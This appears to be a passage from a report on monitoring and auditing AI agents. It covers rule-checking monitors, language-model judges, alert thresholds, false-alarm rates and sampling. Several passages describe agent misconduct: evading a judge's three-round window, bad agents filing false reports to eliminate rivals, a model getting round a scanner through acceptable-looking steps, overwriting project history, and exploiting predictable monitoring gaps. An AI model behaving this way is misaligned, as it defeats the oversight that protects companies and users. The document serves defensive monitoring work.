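
Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, tested rules of this kind on real runs of AI agents. Their system enforces the written instructions that come with agent "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. It works in three stages:

1. It converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, an outcome and a short record of the output. A file read becomes the same kind of event whether the agent used a shell command or a special tool.
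2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the written instructions into formal rules. It may use only actions and values that occur in the run, and it has to report any instruction it cannot translate.
3. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, compares the rules with the events. If they conflict, it names the step responsible.

The rule language has six standard forms. One forbids an action outright, and another allows an action only after a different action has happened. A third forbids an action after a trigger until something resolves it. This is almost the same as the open-request test, which forbids placing an order after a request for approval until the approval arrives. Rules can also require two events to share the same value, so approval for a printer does not count as approval for the desks. But the published language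 has no operator for adding up amounts, so a company would have to compute the weekly total elsewhere.

Li and colleagues assembled 152 runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without. VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 violations (95.8% recall) and raised 8 false alarms (89.6% precision). They gave the same policies and runs to two systems that judge each action as the agent proposes it. AgentSpec caught 34 violations with 12 false alarms, and Progent caught 40 with 47 false alarms.

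VIGIL only slightly outperformed AgentSpec on two other sets of tests, where a single action is usually enough to reveal the violation. This is good evidence that VIGIL's advantage comes from using the history, although Li and colleagues had to adapt the competing systems to their test themselves.

The labeling process makes all the systems look somewhat better than they are. A language model first picked out runs whose instructions contained a rule that a monitor could check against the trace, and people then inspected each candidate. They kept a run as a violation only if they could identify both the broken rule and the events that broke it, and they discarded runs with ambiguous instructions or too little evidence. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it removes many of the cases on which a company's own auditors would disagree.

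Violations were also far more common in the test than they are likely to be in actual use. VIGIL wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless runs. At the purchasing agent's base rate of 50 violations in 10,000, a monitor with these error rates would catch about 48 violations and raise about 995 false alarms, so fewer than one in twenty alerts would be correct.

Li and colleagues traced their remaining errors to two causes. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script called secure_archive.py, which made an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. The monitor recorded only that a script had run. Some false alarms came from errors in translating the instructions. One set of instructions restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

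VIGIL also checked 216 runs of skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations, for a precision of 77%. Recall can't be calculated because the paper doesn't report how many violations VIGIL missed.

In some of these cases, the relevant knowledge was spread out, as it was at AT&T. One document in a bundle of security-testing skills explained that an error-checking tool maps more than 16 terabytes of virtual address space without reserving it. Others explained how to switch off the memory limits in two testing programs, which use different names for the setting. No document stated the rule connecting the tool to the limits, and the agent left the limits on, which can spoil the test without any warning. VIGIL caught this only because Li and colleagues had supplied the general rule from the tool's documentation.

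### C-Trace and the meaning of consent

C-Trace has a narrower rule language. For each application, someone writes a short policy that lists the permitted purposes, the kinds of personal data each purpose needs, and the purpose of each tool. A refund, for instance, may need an email address and an order number. If the agent also passes on a date of birth, C-Trace reports a violation of the data minimisation rule.

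Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace with 400 hostile conversations for each of four agents. They set up the agents never to refuse a request, so that the model's refusals couldn't improve the monitor's results. They also tested Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for personal data in each message separately and had no record of whether the customer had consented earlier. With Presidio, attempts to get round consent on the shopping assistant still succeeded almost every time. None succeeded with C-Trace when its labels were perfect. As with VIGIL, accuracy depended more on the labels than on the logic. When Li and colleagues stopped VIGIL from reading the arguments of commands, its recall fell by 32 percentage points.

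The C-Trace rules were also written in three programming languages, and the versions agreed on hundreds of conversations. This rules out many programming mistakes, but all three versions could still contain the same misreading of the law. The erasure rule, for example, leaves out the law's exceptions, such as data that a company must legally keep. A company would have to add those exceptions itself.

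Kahani and colleagues used a separate fixed procedure, which read the trace and the policy, to decide whether an attack had succeeded. They then gave a language model, GPT-4o mini, the text of the law and asked it to judge 251 of the violations independently. It agreed with the procedure on 88% of them, with 100% agreement on erasure and 99% on data minimisation, but only 71% on consent. They attribute the low figure to real ambiguity about when a message sent through a support channel needs consent. If they are right, a better monitor would not resolve the disagreement, because someone first has to decide what the law requires in such a case.

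### Language models as judges

Some norms are hard to express as formal rules. "Act in the customer's interest" doesn't specify an action to forbid or an order of events. The usual solution is a *language-model judge*, a model that receives the trace and a plain-language version of the norm and decides whether the agent complied.

Li and colleagues included such a judge in their comparison, again using Claude Opus 4.6. It caught 48 of the 72 violations and raised 5 false alarms. When it reported a violation, it was right about as often as VIGIL. It also did practically as well as VIGIL on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which a single action usually shows the violation. It was weaker at noticing that a required step had never happened. Newer models may miss fewer violations. The comparison included only violations that a formal rule could express, so it does not measure how well a judge handles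 norms that formal rules can't express, which is where companies most need one.

Ye and Steinhardt used norms closer to that kind in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026). In their simulations, groups of agents competed to market products on social media, win users for a chatbot service, or catch fish from a shared lake. The agents received norms in plain language, adapted from real documents such as Meta's advertising standards, which forbid deceptive claims. Ye and Steinhardt made half the agents "bad" by either training them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or telling them to win at all costs.

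A judge model decided which agents had really broken a norm. It read each agent's last three rounds and chose between no violation, uncertain and clear violation, and only clear violations counted. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81 to 89% of agents, depending on the simulation. Where the two differed, the cheaper judge was more likely to have missed a violation than to have flagged one that hadn't happened. An agent that spreads its misconduct over more than three rounds could also escape detection, just as an agent that waits eight days can escape a seven-day limit.

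The agents could report one another, and in the simplest version any report removed the accused agent from the simulation. The bad agents used reports against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, bad agents trained on harmful material filed many more false reports than good agents did, although nobody had trained them to do so. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because an agent that overfishes harms everyone else on the lake. The rates of false reporting are probably somewhat too high, because Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false when the judge had not flagged the accused agent, and the judge may have missed some violations. But only the bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors.

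Ye and Steinhardt then had a small model check reports before anything happened to the accused, and gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

```
reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))
```

Here *v* is the number of reports that the checking model accepted, *f* is the number it rejected, and *k* sets how severe the penalty is. Every agent starts with a reputation of about 0.67. With *k* at 3, one rejected report lowers that to 0.33, and the agent then needs six accepted reports to return to its starting level. After two rejected reports, it needs eighteen. Reports from agents with a poor reputation carry less weight and eventually stop triggering checks.

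This version ranked first or second out of five in eleven of the twelve combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. It does not protect against an agent that tries to deceive the checking model, a case the experiments did not cover.

### What goes into the judge's prompt

Language models have pushed back the limit that accountants ran into. A model can recognise that desk tops and desk legs make desks, without the long list of product codes a programmer would need. It can also draft formal rules from a page of instructions. VIGIL does this in about four seconds on average, whereas AT&T's team had to interview its experts.

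But somebody still has to decide what the rule means. If the company asks a judge whether the agent has split an order but doesn't define splitting, the judge may or may not flag the canteen's coffee. If the prompt adds that orders count as one purchase when they serve a single need, the company has written a rule after all, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a single need.

The rule "Act in the customer's interest" leaves even more open to interpretation. Say one approved supplier sells a chair for $130 and delivers in three weeks, while another charges $150 and delivers tomorrow. The prompt can state how much quick delivery is worth. If it doesn't, the model will apply some preference from its training, which the company did not choose and an auditor cannot look up.

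Mistakes are also easier to correct in a formal rule than in a judge's verdict. When VIGIL's language model dropped the word "bulk", the mistake was visible in the formal rule, and an employee could have fixed it for all later runs. A judge that makes the same mistake leaves a verdict and perhaps an explanation, and may decide differently the next time. Kaptein and colleagues therefore insist that a policy must always return the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce it. They still allow for judges by treating the judge's verdict as one more step in the agent's path. A fixed rule could then require a favourable verdict before any order above $500. An auditor could confirm that the rule had worked, but not that the verdict was right.

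Siemens's division of labour therefore seems right for agents too. Code should check the spending limit, the weekly total and the list of approved suppliers. A judge can assess whether the agent chose well between two chairs, provided the company treats the judge's prompt like any other control. It should record each version of the prompt and test every change on past purchases that the purchasing staff have already judged. If the staff cannot agree on which chair the agent should have bought, the company has no right answer to test the judge against.

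## Setting exception thresholds

A test often produces a number, such as a week's spending with one supplier or the probability that an order breaks a rule. Somebody then has to choose the *threshold*, the value at which an item becomes an exception. A low threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Accountants have set thresholds in three main ways: as a fixed limit, as a distance from an expected value, and as a minimum probability.

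### Fixed limits

A fixed threshold is easy to explain and check, and it can differ from the limit in the company's rule. The weekly-total test for split orders flags the canteen because the canteen spends up to $1,600 with one supplier in seven days. If the company raises the test's threshold from $1,000 to $1,700, the test no longer flags the canteen and still catches the twelve chairs, which total $1,800, but it misses the three desks, which total $1,200.

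The choice gets harder when a monitor has several limits. Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, imagine a purchasing monitor that flags transactions above $50,000, suppliers less than two years old, purchases without competing bids, and suppliers in tax havens. A genuine $75,000 computer purchase from a start-up breaks two limits. A $49,999 purchase made without competing bids from a 25-month-old supplier in the Cayman Islands also breaks two, so a count of broken limits ranks the two purchases equally.

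Svanberg and colleagues also object that auditors cannot predict how many exceptions a new limit will produce. If a $50,000 limit produces 10,000 exceptions, they argue, nobody knows how many a $75,000 limit will produce until the system runs again. This objection seems weak for a single limit, since a company can test the new figure on last year's orders. It is stronger when there are several limits, because the effect of changing one depends on the others.

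### How much money is on a tape?

A fixed limit works badly for a figure that rises and falls with business activity. Auditors can instead estimate what the figure should be and raise an alarm when the actual figure differs too much from the estimate.

Vasarhelyi illustrated this in 1996 with a fictitious version of AT&T's long-distance billing. Telephone companies send in their call records on magnetic tapes. The billing system reads the tapes into datasets, sorts the calls by account, prices them, applies discounts and prints the bills. On average, 2.3 tapes make one dataset, and a dataset holds 130,000 messages (records of calls). Each message is worth $0.71, and 47% of the volume gets a 25% discount. One tape should therefore lead to about $35,400 of billing:

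```
messages per tape       =  130,000 / 2.3           ≈  56,500
value before discounts  =  56,500 × $0.71          ≈  $40,100
average discount        =  25% × 47%               =  11.75%
billing per tape        =  $40,100 × (1 − 0.1175)  ≈  $35,400
```

But the number of tapes per dataset varies, and Vasarhelyi gives a range of 1.8 to 2.8 for a fairly stable process. At 1.8, each tape carries more calls and should lead to about $45,300 of billing, compared with about $29,100 at 2.8. If the auditors accept anything in that range, then when 100 tapes arrive they expect $3.54 million, but a shortfall raises no alarm unless billing drops below $2.91 million. The system could therefore lose the contents of seventeen tapes without triggering an alarm.

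A narrower range would catch smaller losses but raise more false alarms. Vasarhelyi mentions one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, as a possible range. If the daily ratio follows a bell curve, a range of one standard deviation on either side of the average gives a false alarm on about one day in three. Two standard deviations give a false alarm on about one day in 22, and three on about one day in 370.

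Better information about the process can make the range narrower without adding false alarms. In Vasarhelyi's example, the independent telephone companies average 0.7 tapes per dataset and the Bell companies 2.7. The overall average is 2.3, so about a fifth of the datasets come from the independents. If their share rose to half, the average would fall to 1.7 and raise an alarm, even though neither group's ratio had changed. If one independent company's ratio jumped from 0.7 to 2.0, it would still be inside the common range and raise no alarm. Separate thresholds for the two groups solve both problems. A company could likewise keep separate baselines for its purchasing agent's canteen and IT purchases.

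### Continuity equations

The billing calculation joins several *continuity equations*. A continuity equation relates the amount entering one stage of a process to the amount expected at the next, using a known proportion and sometimes a known delay. The units the auditors count change along the way, from tapes to datasets, messages, call minutes, dollars and finally printed bills.

Auditors who check only the final dollar total have to allow for variation in every earlier stage, so it is usually better to compare neighbouring stages. If a dataset disappears between reading and sorting, a count of datasets shows the loss immediately, while the drop in that day's billing may look like the result of fewer phone calls.

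Kogan, Alles and colleagues (2014), in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*, applied anomaly-detection models to the purchasing records of a large health-care provider. The models predicted each day's figures from the links between orders, deliveries and payments, and treated a figure too far from its prediction as an anomaly. To measure the models' accuracy, the researchers planted ("seeded") errors of several sizes in records that the models had not been fitted to. They then counted how many planted errors each model missed and how often it raised an alarm on days without a planted error.

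The models performed better when the researchers corrected each detected error before predicting the next figures. An uncorrected error distorts later predictions, and a yearly audit would find it too late to prevent that. Because the researchers had planted errors in the records, they had a complete list of what the models should find, which auditors almost never have. But the list included only errors the researchers had thought of, and any genuine error that a model flagged would count as a false alarm.

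The purchasing company could use the same links to catch the chairs bought with a stored card, provided it matches individual payments to orders. If it compared only monthly totals, $1,800 could easily go unnoticed in the normal variation of a large purchasing budget. Continuity equations don't help with split orders, because two $900 orders lead to two deliveries and two payments, and the records balance.

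They are more useful for checking whether the agent's trace is complete. The trace should record exactly as many calls to a tool as the tool received, apart from calls still in transit, so the company can treat any lasting difference as an exception.

### Scoring 131,039 pension records

Svanberg and colleagues argue for the third kind of threshold, a minimum probability. They worked with SPV, the agency that administers pensions for Swedish government employees. Employers sometimes fail to tell SPV that someone has left, or report a departure that did not happen. The data covered 131,039 people, and someone had later corrected such an error for 6,538 of them (about 5%).

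The researchers gave this history to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program that builds a series of decision trees, each meant to correct the mistakes of the ones before it. The program used more than 130 facts about each person's employment to estimate the probability that the record contained an error. To test it fairly, the researchers divided the data into ten parts, trained the program on nine, scored the tenth, and repeated this until they had scored every part.

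At a threshold of 0.5, the program flagged 1,612 records, and 1,177 of them were known errors. Svanberg and colleagues give only precision and recall for the lower thresholds, but we can use those to estimate how many records the program flags. At 0.1, recall is 0.70, so the program finds about 4,580 of the 6,538 known errors. Precision is 0.26, so it flags about 4,580 / 0.26 ≈ 17,600 records to find them.

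| Threshold | Records to review | Known errors found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,612 | 1,177 | 435 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | about 2,310 | about 1,500 | about 810 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | about 3,580 | about 1,900 | about 1,680 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | about 9,260 | about 3,330 | about 5,930 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | about 17,600 | about 4,580 | about 13,020 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

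If each review takes fifteen minutes, one person could work through the list at a threshold of 0.5 in about ten weeks, but the list at 0.1 would take more than two years.

At a threshold of 0.5, the program found 18% of the known errors. In one passage, Svanberg and colleagues write of identifying 73% of errors at that threshold, but that figure is the precision, the share of flagged items that were errors.

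The 18% is based only on errors that somebody had already found and corrected, which Svanberg and colleagues think are probably a small part of the total. Some of the 435 "false alarms" may be real errors that nobody had noticed, in which case the true precision is higher than 0.73. The true recall is unknown, as it usually is. The program also learned from past corrections, so it may be poor at finding the kinds of error that people often overlook.

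Accuracy, the share of records a program classifies correctly, is a bad guide for setting the threshold. A program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on these data, because 95% of the records have no known error. At the threshold of 0.1, the program is only about 88% accurate, but it finds more than two thirds of the known errors.

### What a missed violation costs

Precision and recall describe the choice but don't settle it. For that, a company needs two costs. Let *p* be the probability that an item is a violation, *C* the cost of reviewing it, and *M* the loss that a review would prevent if it is one. A review is worth its cost when

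```
p × M > C,   that is, when   p > C / M
```

The right threshold is therefore *C* / *M*. If it costs $10 to review an order and an undetected violation costs $200, the company should review every order with a probability of a violation above 0.05. For SPV, a threshold of 0.5 would be right if an undetected error cost twice as much as a review, and 0.1 if it cost ten times as much. Svanberg and colleagues state the same rule in words, but without SPV's costs they could not say which threshold the agency should use.

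The rule applies to the least suspicious item on the list, not the average one. When SPV lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, it adds about 8,340 records to the list and finds about 1,250 more errors. Only 15% of the added records contain a known error, compared with 26% of the whole list. An auditor who looked only at the 26% would overestimate how many errors the added reviews find.

The same subtraction gives a rough check on the scores. Records with scores between 0.1 and 0.2 should contain errors 10 to 20% of the time, and the subtraction gives 15%. For scores between 0.2 and 0.3, it gives about 25%. The program's scores thus seem to behave like real probabilities, at least for known errors, as the cost rule requires. If a language model reports a 5% chance of a violation, the company can't use that number in the formula until it has checked how often violations occur when the model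 reports 5%.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise a violation when they see one, but they may not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can ask the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

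If reviewers catch only a share *h* of the violations they review, the threshold rises to *C* / (*h* × *M*). With *h* at 13.6%, a violation must be about seven times as costly to justify a review. People who investigate alerts should do much better than these testers, who were clicking through mostly harmless requests in a test project that wasn't their own. But a company that has never measured *h* is probably either setting its threshold too low for its reviewers or using the wrong reviewers.

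### A million actions a day

The pension records were a fairly easy case because one in twenty had a known error. Violations by AI agents are likely to be much rarer. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of which are violations. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of proper actions, which would be a good result in most published tests.

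It raises 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, since 1% of 999,900 is 9,999. Of the day's 10,094 alerts, fewer than one in a hundred is real. The general formula for precision, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, is

```
precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))
```

If each alert takes five minutes to review, the company would need about 105 people working eight-hour days to review them all. Raising recall to 100% would add only five correct alerts. To make half the alerts correct at the same recall, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,500 proper actions.

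A learned probability score may not be an option. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and they advise against using their method below 0.5%. The purchasing agent, with 50 violations in 10,000 orders a year, is at that lower limit and would take twenty years to produce 1,000 examples. The million-action company would have 1,000 violations in ten days, if somebody found and labelled them, so its problem is more the low violation rate than a shortage of examples.

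Svanberg and colleagues do not always keep to their own limit on how few errors are enough to train on. They claim that a probability threshold would have left auditors in a US county with less to check than an earlier method did. But only seven of the county's 6,980 suspected duplicate payments were real, an error rate of 0.1%, and by the researchers' own advice that is too few errors to train on.

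The cost rule also works less well when a violation is both rare and severe. If a review costs $5, the threshold is 1% for a violation that costs $500, but one in ten million for a leak of the whole customer database that would cost $50 million. Hardly any monitor could rule out a leak with that much confidence, so the company would have to review practically every action, at $5 million a day.

Nobody can check a score that small either, because it would take tens of millions of labelled actions to find even a few leaks. The cost of the leak is a guess, and guessing $5 million instead of $50 million makes the threshold ten times higher. The formula also gives the same weight to one loss of $50 million as to 100,000 losses of $500, although only the first might bankrupt the company.

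*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which the strain appeared at a far lower cost ratio. AI reviewers judged patches (small changes to software). In the most separated design, ordinary code outside the language model applied a threshold calculated from the costs. When a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection cost the same, these systems accepted 58 to 68% of the patches. When a wrong acceptance cost ten times as much, every version rejected every patch. At that ratio, a reviewer should accept a patch only if the chance that it is bad is below one in eleven, and the reviewers could not tell good patches from bad ones well enough for any patch to meet that threshold.

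For severe violations, it is therefore usually better for the company to remove the access that makes the violation possible, or to require approval for every action of that type, than to rely on the score. For example, Anthropic's monitor has "hard denies", which are actions it is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, however harmless a particular case looks. A user who wants such an action has to run it personally or switch to another mode. The threshold for these actions is in effect zero, although the monitor still has to recognise them.

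### Alert rates of monitors in use

Several developers published figures for working monitors in 2025 and 2026. These monitors flag very different amounts, mainly because a false alarm has much worse consequences for some than for others.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most detailed account of setting thresholds. A language model checks the agent's riskier actions in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it would block the action, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step. The two prompts differ only in the last instruction, so the threshold depends partly on wording.

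On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

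At these rates, the million-action company would send about 85,000 actions a day to the second stage, too many for any human team to read, but a model can read them. The full system would block about 83 violations and 4,000 proper actions, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. Anthropic can tolerate this because the agent usually just has to make one more attempt after a wrong block, and nobody has to investigate it. In addition to the model's judgment, the system has a fixed limit that brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

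Moving the threshold would do little to reduce the remaining misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed software change, and the agent treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this error by changing the prompt but found no revision whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

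An outside test gave much worse figures. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the monitor missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's permission, or 81%, and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones, or 19.8%. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so its cases were harder than most in ordinary work. Some of the forbidden actions also never reached the model, because Anthropic's system lets the agent edit files inside its own project without a check. The model missed 70.3% of the forbidden actions it was supposed to judge.

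The 17% and 81% figures can both be right. A monitor's precision changes with the base rate, and its recall and false-alarm rate depend on how closely the violations resemble permitted work. A company should therefore choose its threshold using its own agents' actions, including some difficult ones, rather than a developer's published rates.

OpenAI reduces the number of reviews by running its programming agent, Codex, in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm. Codex needs permission only for actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to a separate AI reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases, and stopped and asked the user in the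 other three. At the same rates, a million actions would lead to 700 refusals and 300 questions to users.

That is a manageable number, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the refusals were correct. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in an artificial test set. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, but this may only show that it is as lenient as the users. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, and suspects that they often do so without reading them.

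The sandbox is also a threshold, since nothing inside it goes to the reviewer, and an agent could do something harmful there unseen. OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*, still recommends changing this boundary when too many ordinary actions need review. It advises users to "fix the boundary first" instead of teaching the reviewer to approve those actions. The purchasing company could similarly approve a weekly budget for the canteen's coffee and milk, take those orders out of the split-order test, and keep the threshold low for everything else.

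A monitor that gives advice may need a higher threshold than one that blocks, because people can ignore advice. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic reviewer that checks code for serious bugs. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5-Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI favoured precision over recall for this reviewer, to keep the trust of the programmers who read its comments. The reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This percentage is only a rough measure of precision, since a programmer can accept a wrong comment or ignore a correct one.

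When people have to read every alert, the number of alerts has to be small. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, mentions a monitor of agent activity whose second stage passes about 50 complete agent runs a week to researchers. A team can read that many properly. But a company that sets its threshold by how much its staff can read is also deciding how much a missed violation is worth, and it should work out that figure and consider whether it agrees with it.

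A search for past incidents can use a much lower threshold, because nobody is waiting for the answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the first stage of one such search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. One person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read them at one minute each. Anthropic instead reviewed them using its own models and tools for examining models' internal activity.

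### When the threshold goes out of date

A threshold that was right in January may be wrong by June because the data have gradually changed. Auditors and engineers call this change *drift*, and they call resetting the threshold to allow for it *recalibration*. For example, a printer that cost $960 last year costs $1,008 after a 5% price rise, so it now needs approval under the $1,000 rule. Svanberg and colleagues note that growth also changes the usual size and number of a company's transactions, so fixed limits need to be reset.

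Machine learning doesn't remove this work, because people must find and label some of the new errors before a company can retrain a model on new data. Svanberg and colleagues proposed retraining but did not test it. They treated the pension records as if they had all arrived at once, and they advise against their overall method where business processes change quickly.

AI agents can change faster than most business processes. When the developer of the underlying model releases a new version, the purchasing agent may suddenly start to write longer order descriptions or compare more suppliers, and a monitor trained on the old behavior may flag all of the new behavior. If the monitor is also a language model, an update can change its scores while the threshold stays the same. The company should retest the threshold after either update, using recent actions that people have labelled.

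A company should keep some of its test actions out of the tuning, or it will learn only that the new settings work on the cases used to choose them. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve its monitor, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the monitor on a second set that Anthropic had not seen. The improved monitor caught about half the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report the effect on false alarms, which a company would also need to know before adopting the new settings.

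The alert rate alone is weak evidence that a threshold is still right. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a blocked action, and calls this evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing down legitimate tasks. But if the false-alarm rate were 0.4% per action, a session of 26 proper actions would also have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Only a check of the blocked actions can show whether they were violations or false alarms.

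Automatic recalibration can also lead the monitor to treat violations as normal. Suppose the company flags any week in which the agent's unapproved spending is more than 20% above the average of the previous four weeks. If the agent splits a few more orders each week and this spending grows by 5% a week, it stays about 13% above that average and never triggers an alert, even though after a year it is more than twelve times as high as at the start. The company can prevent this by leaving confirmed violations out of the average, much as Kogan and colleagues corrected detected errors before the next prediction. It should also compare current spending with a fixed starting point that only a person can change.

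## Full coverage, sampling and the cost of checking

An ordinary audit sample covers a few hundred records out of perhaps millions. Software made it practical to run simple tests on far more records, since comparing a million orders with the $1,000 limit takes little more effort than comparing a hundred. The promise of continuous auditing was therefore to test every transaction instead of a sample. The IIA now lists "analysis of entire populations" among the techniques open to auditors, although in the summary of the same guide it refers more cautiously to "larger samples".

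### Why sampling came back

A program can compare every order with a rule, but someone still has to check whether each exception is a real violation. According to Svanberg and colleagues, organisations that could not keep up with their exceptions went back to sampling or switched the system off.

A team that can investigate only part of its list can pick items at random or rank them first. In the US county with seven real duplicate payments among 6,980 suspected ones, auditors who checked a random 15% of the list could expect to find one of the seven. An earlier study ranked the list using weights that the auditors gave to different warning signs, and the top 15% contained about four. Seven errors are too few to show how well such a ranking would work elsewhere, and the weights depend on what the local auditors know.

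Svanberg and colleagues reject random sampling as a way of choosing exceptions, and they are right if the goal is to find errors. But auditors who read only the top of a ranked list learn nothing about the errors further down or those that never reached the list. Auditors find few errors in a random sample, but they can use it to estimate how many could remain.

### How large a clean sample must be

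Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen orders and finds no violation. If a share *p* of all orders are violations, each chosen order is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a violation rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample large enough to make that probability at most 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n  ≤  0.05

n  ≥  ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)     (roughly 3 / p when p is small)
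```

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean items needed | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

The confidence level means only that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a sample of 2,995 would contain no violations at most one time in twenty. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 2,995 items are enough for 100,000 orders or for 100 million. Finding a violation increases the sample size needed. To rule out a rate of 0.01% or higher after finding one violation, the auditor needs about 47,400 items.

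The calculation assumes random selection from a complete list. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to help find these transcripts, but missed a set in which a model also had internet access. One of the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, which no sample of the 141,000 could have included.

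An agent that can predict which of its actions people will check also undermines random selection. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring leaves out some agent activity in ways that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to exploit this, so it treated the gap as something like a fixed loss of recall.

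The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. If they recognise only a share *h*, the required sample grows from *n* to about *n* / *h*. To rule out a violation rate of 0.01%, the auditor needs about 60,000 clean items if reviewers recognise 50% of violations, and about 220,000 if they recognise 13.6%, as Claude Code's paid testers did. Trained staff also miss real problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

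### Why an agent's actions are hard to sample

A reviewer who sees a single $400 order for a desk cannot tell that it is the third that week. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a similar example from real use, in which a model got round a scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable, though nobody would have approved the result. For violations like these, *h* is close to zero when people review actions one at a time, so a clean sample of any size is very weak evidence that none occurred.

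The obvious remedy is to review whole tasks, but a sample size calculated for individual actions may then be too small. Suppose a million actions come from 20,000 tasks of 50 actions each, and 100 of the actions are violations. A random sample of 600 tasks contains 30,000 actions. If the violations are in 100 different tasks, the sample has about a 5% chance of missing them all, which matches the formula. If they are all in two tasks, in which the agent broke a rule at every step, the chance is 94%.

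The company could instead choose 30,000 actions at random and read the whole task around each one. This fixes the arithmetic, but the chosen actions would fall in about 15,600 of the 20,000 tasks, so reviewers would have to read most of the day's work.

Counting tasks instead of actions takes less checking. If a random sample of 2,995 tasks contains no violations, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one task in a thousand contains one. This claim is weaker than one about actions, but the company can defend it. A task may still be too small a unit if the agent buys the three desks in three separate tasks. For split orders, a sensible unit is everything the company's agents bought from one supplier in a week.

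A single model update can also change every agent that runs on the model, so the company cannot use a clean sample from before the update as evidence about the new version.

### Checking what the monitor did not flag

To estimate recall, a company also has to sample the actions its monitor did not flag. In the million-action example, the monitor flags 10,094 actions and reviewers confirm 95 violations. Reviewers also check a random 30,000 of the 989,906 unflagged actions and find no violations.

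This rules out a miss rate of 0.01%, but 0.01% of 989,906 is about 99. The company can therefore claim only that

```
recall  ≥  95 / (95 + 99)  ≈  49%
```

The monitor in the example catches 95% of violations, but after 2,500 hours of review the company still cannot show that it catches more than half.

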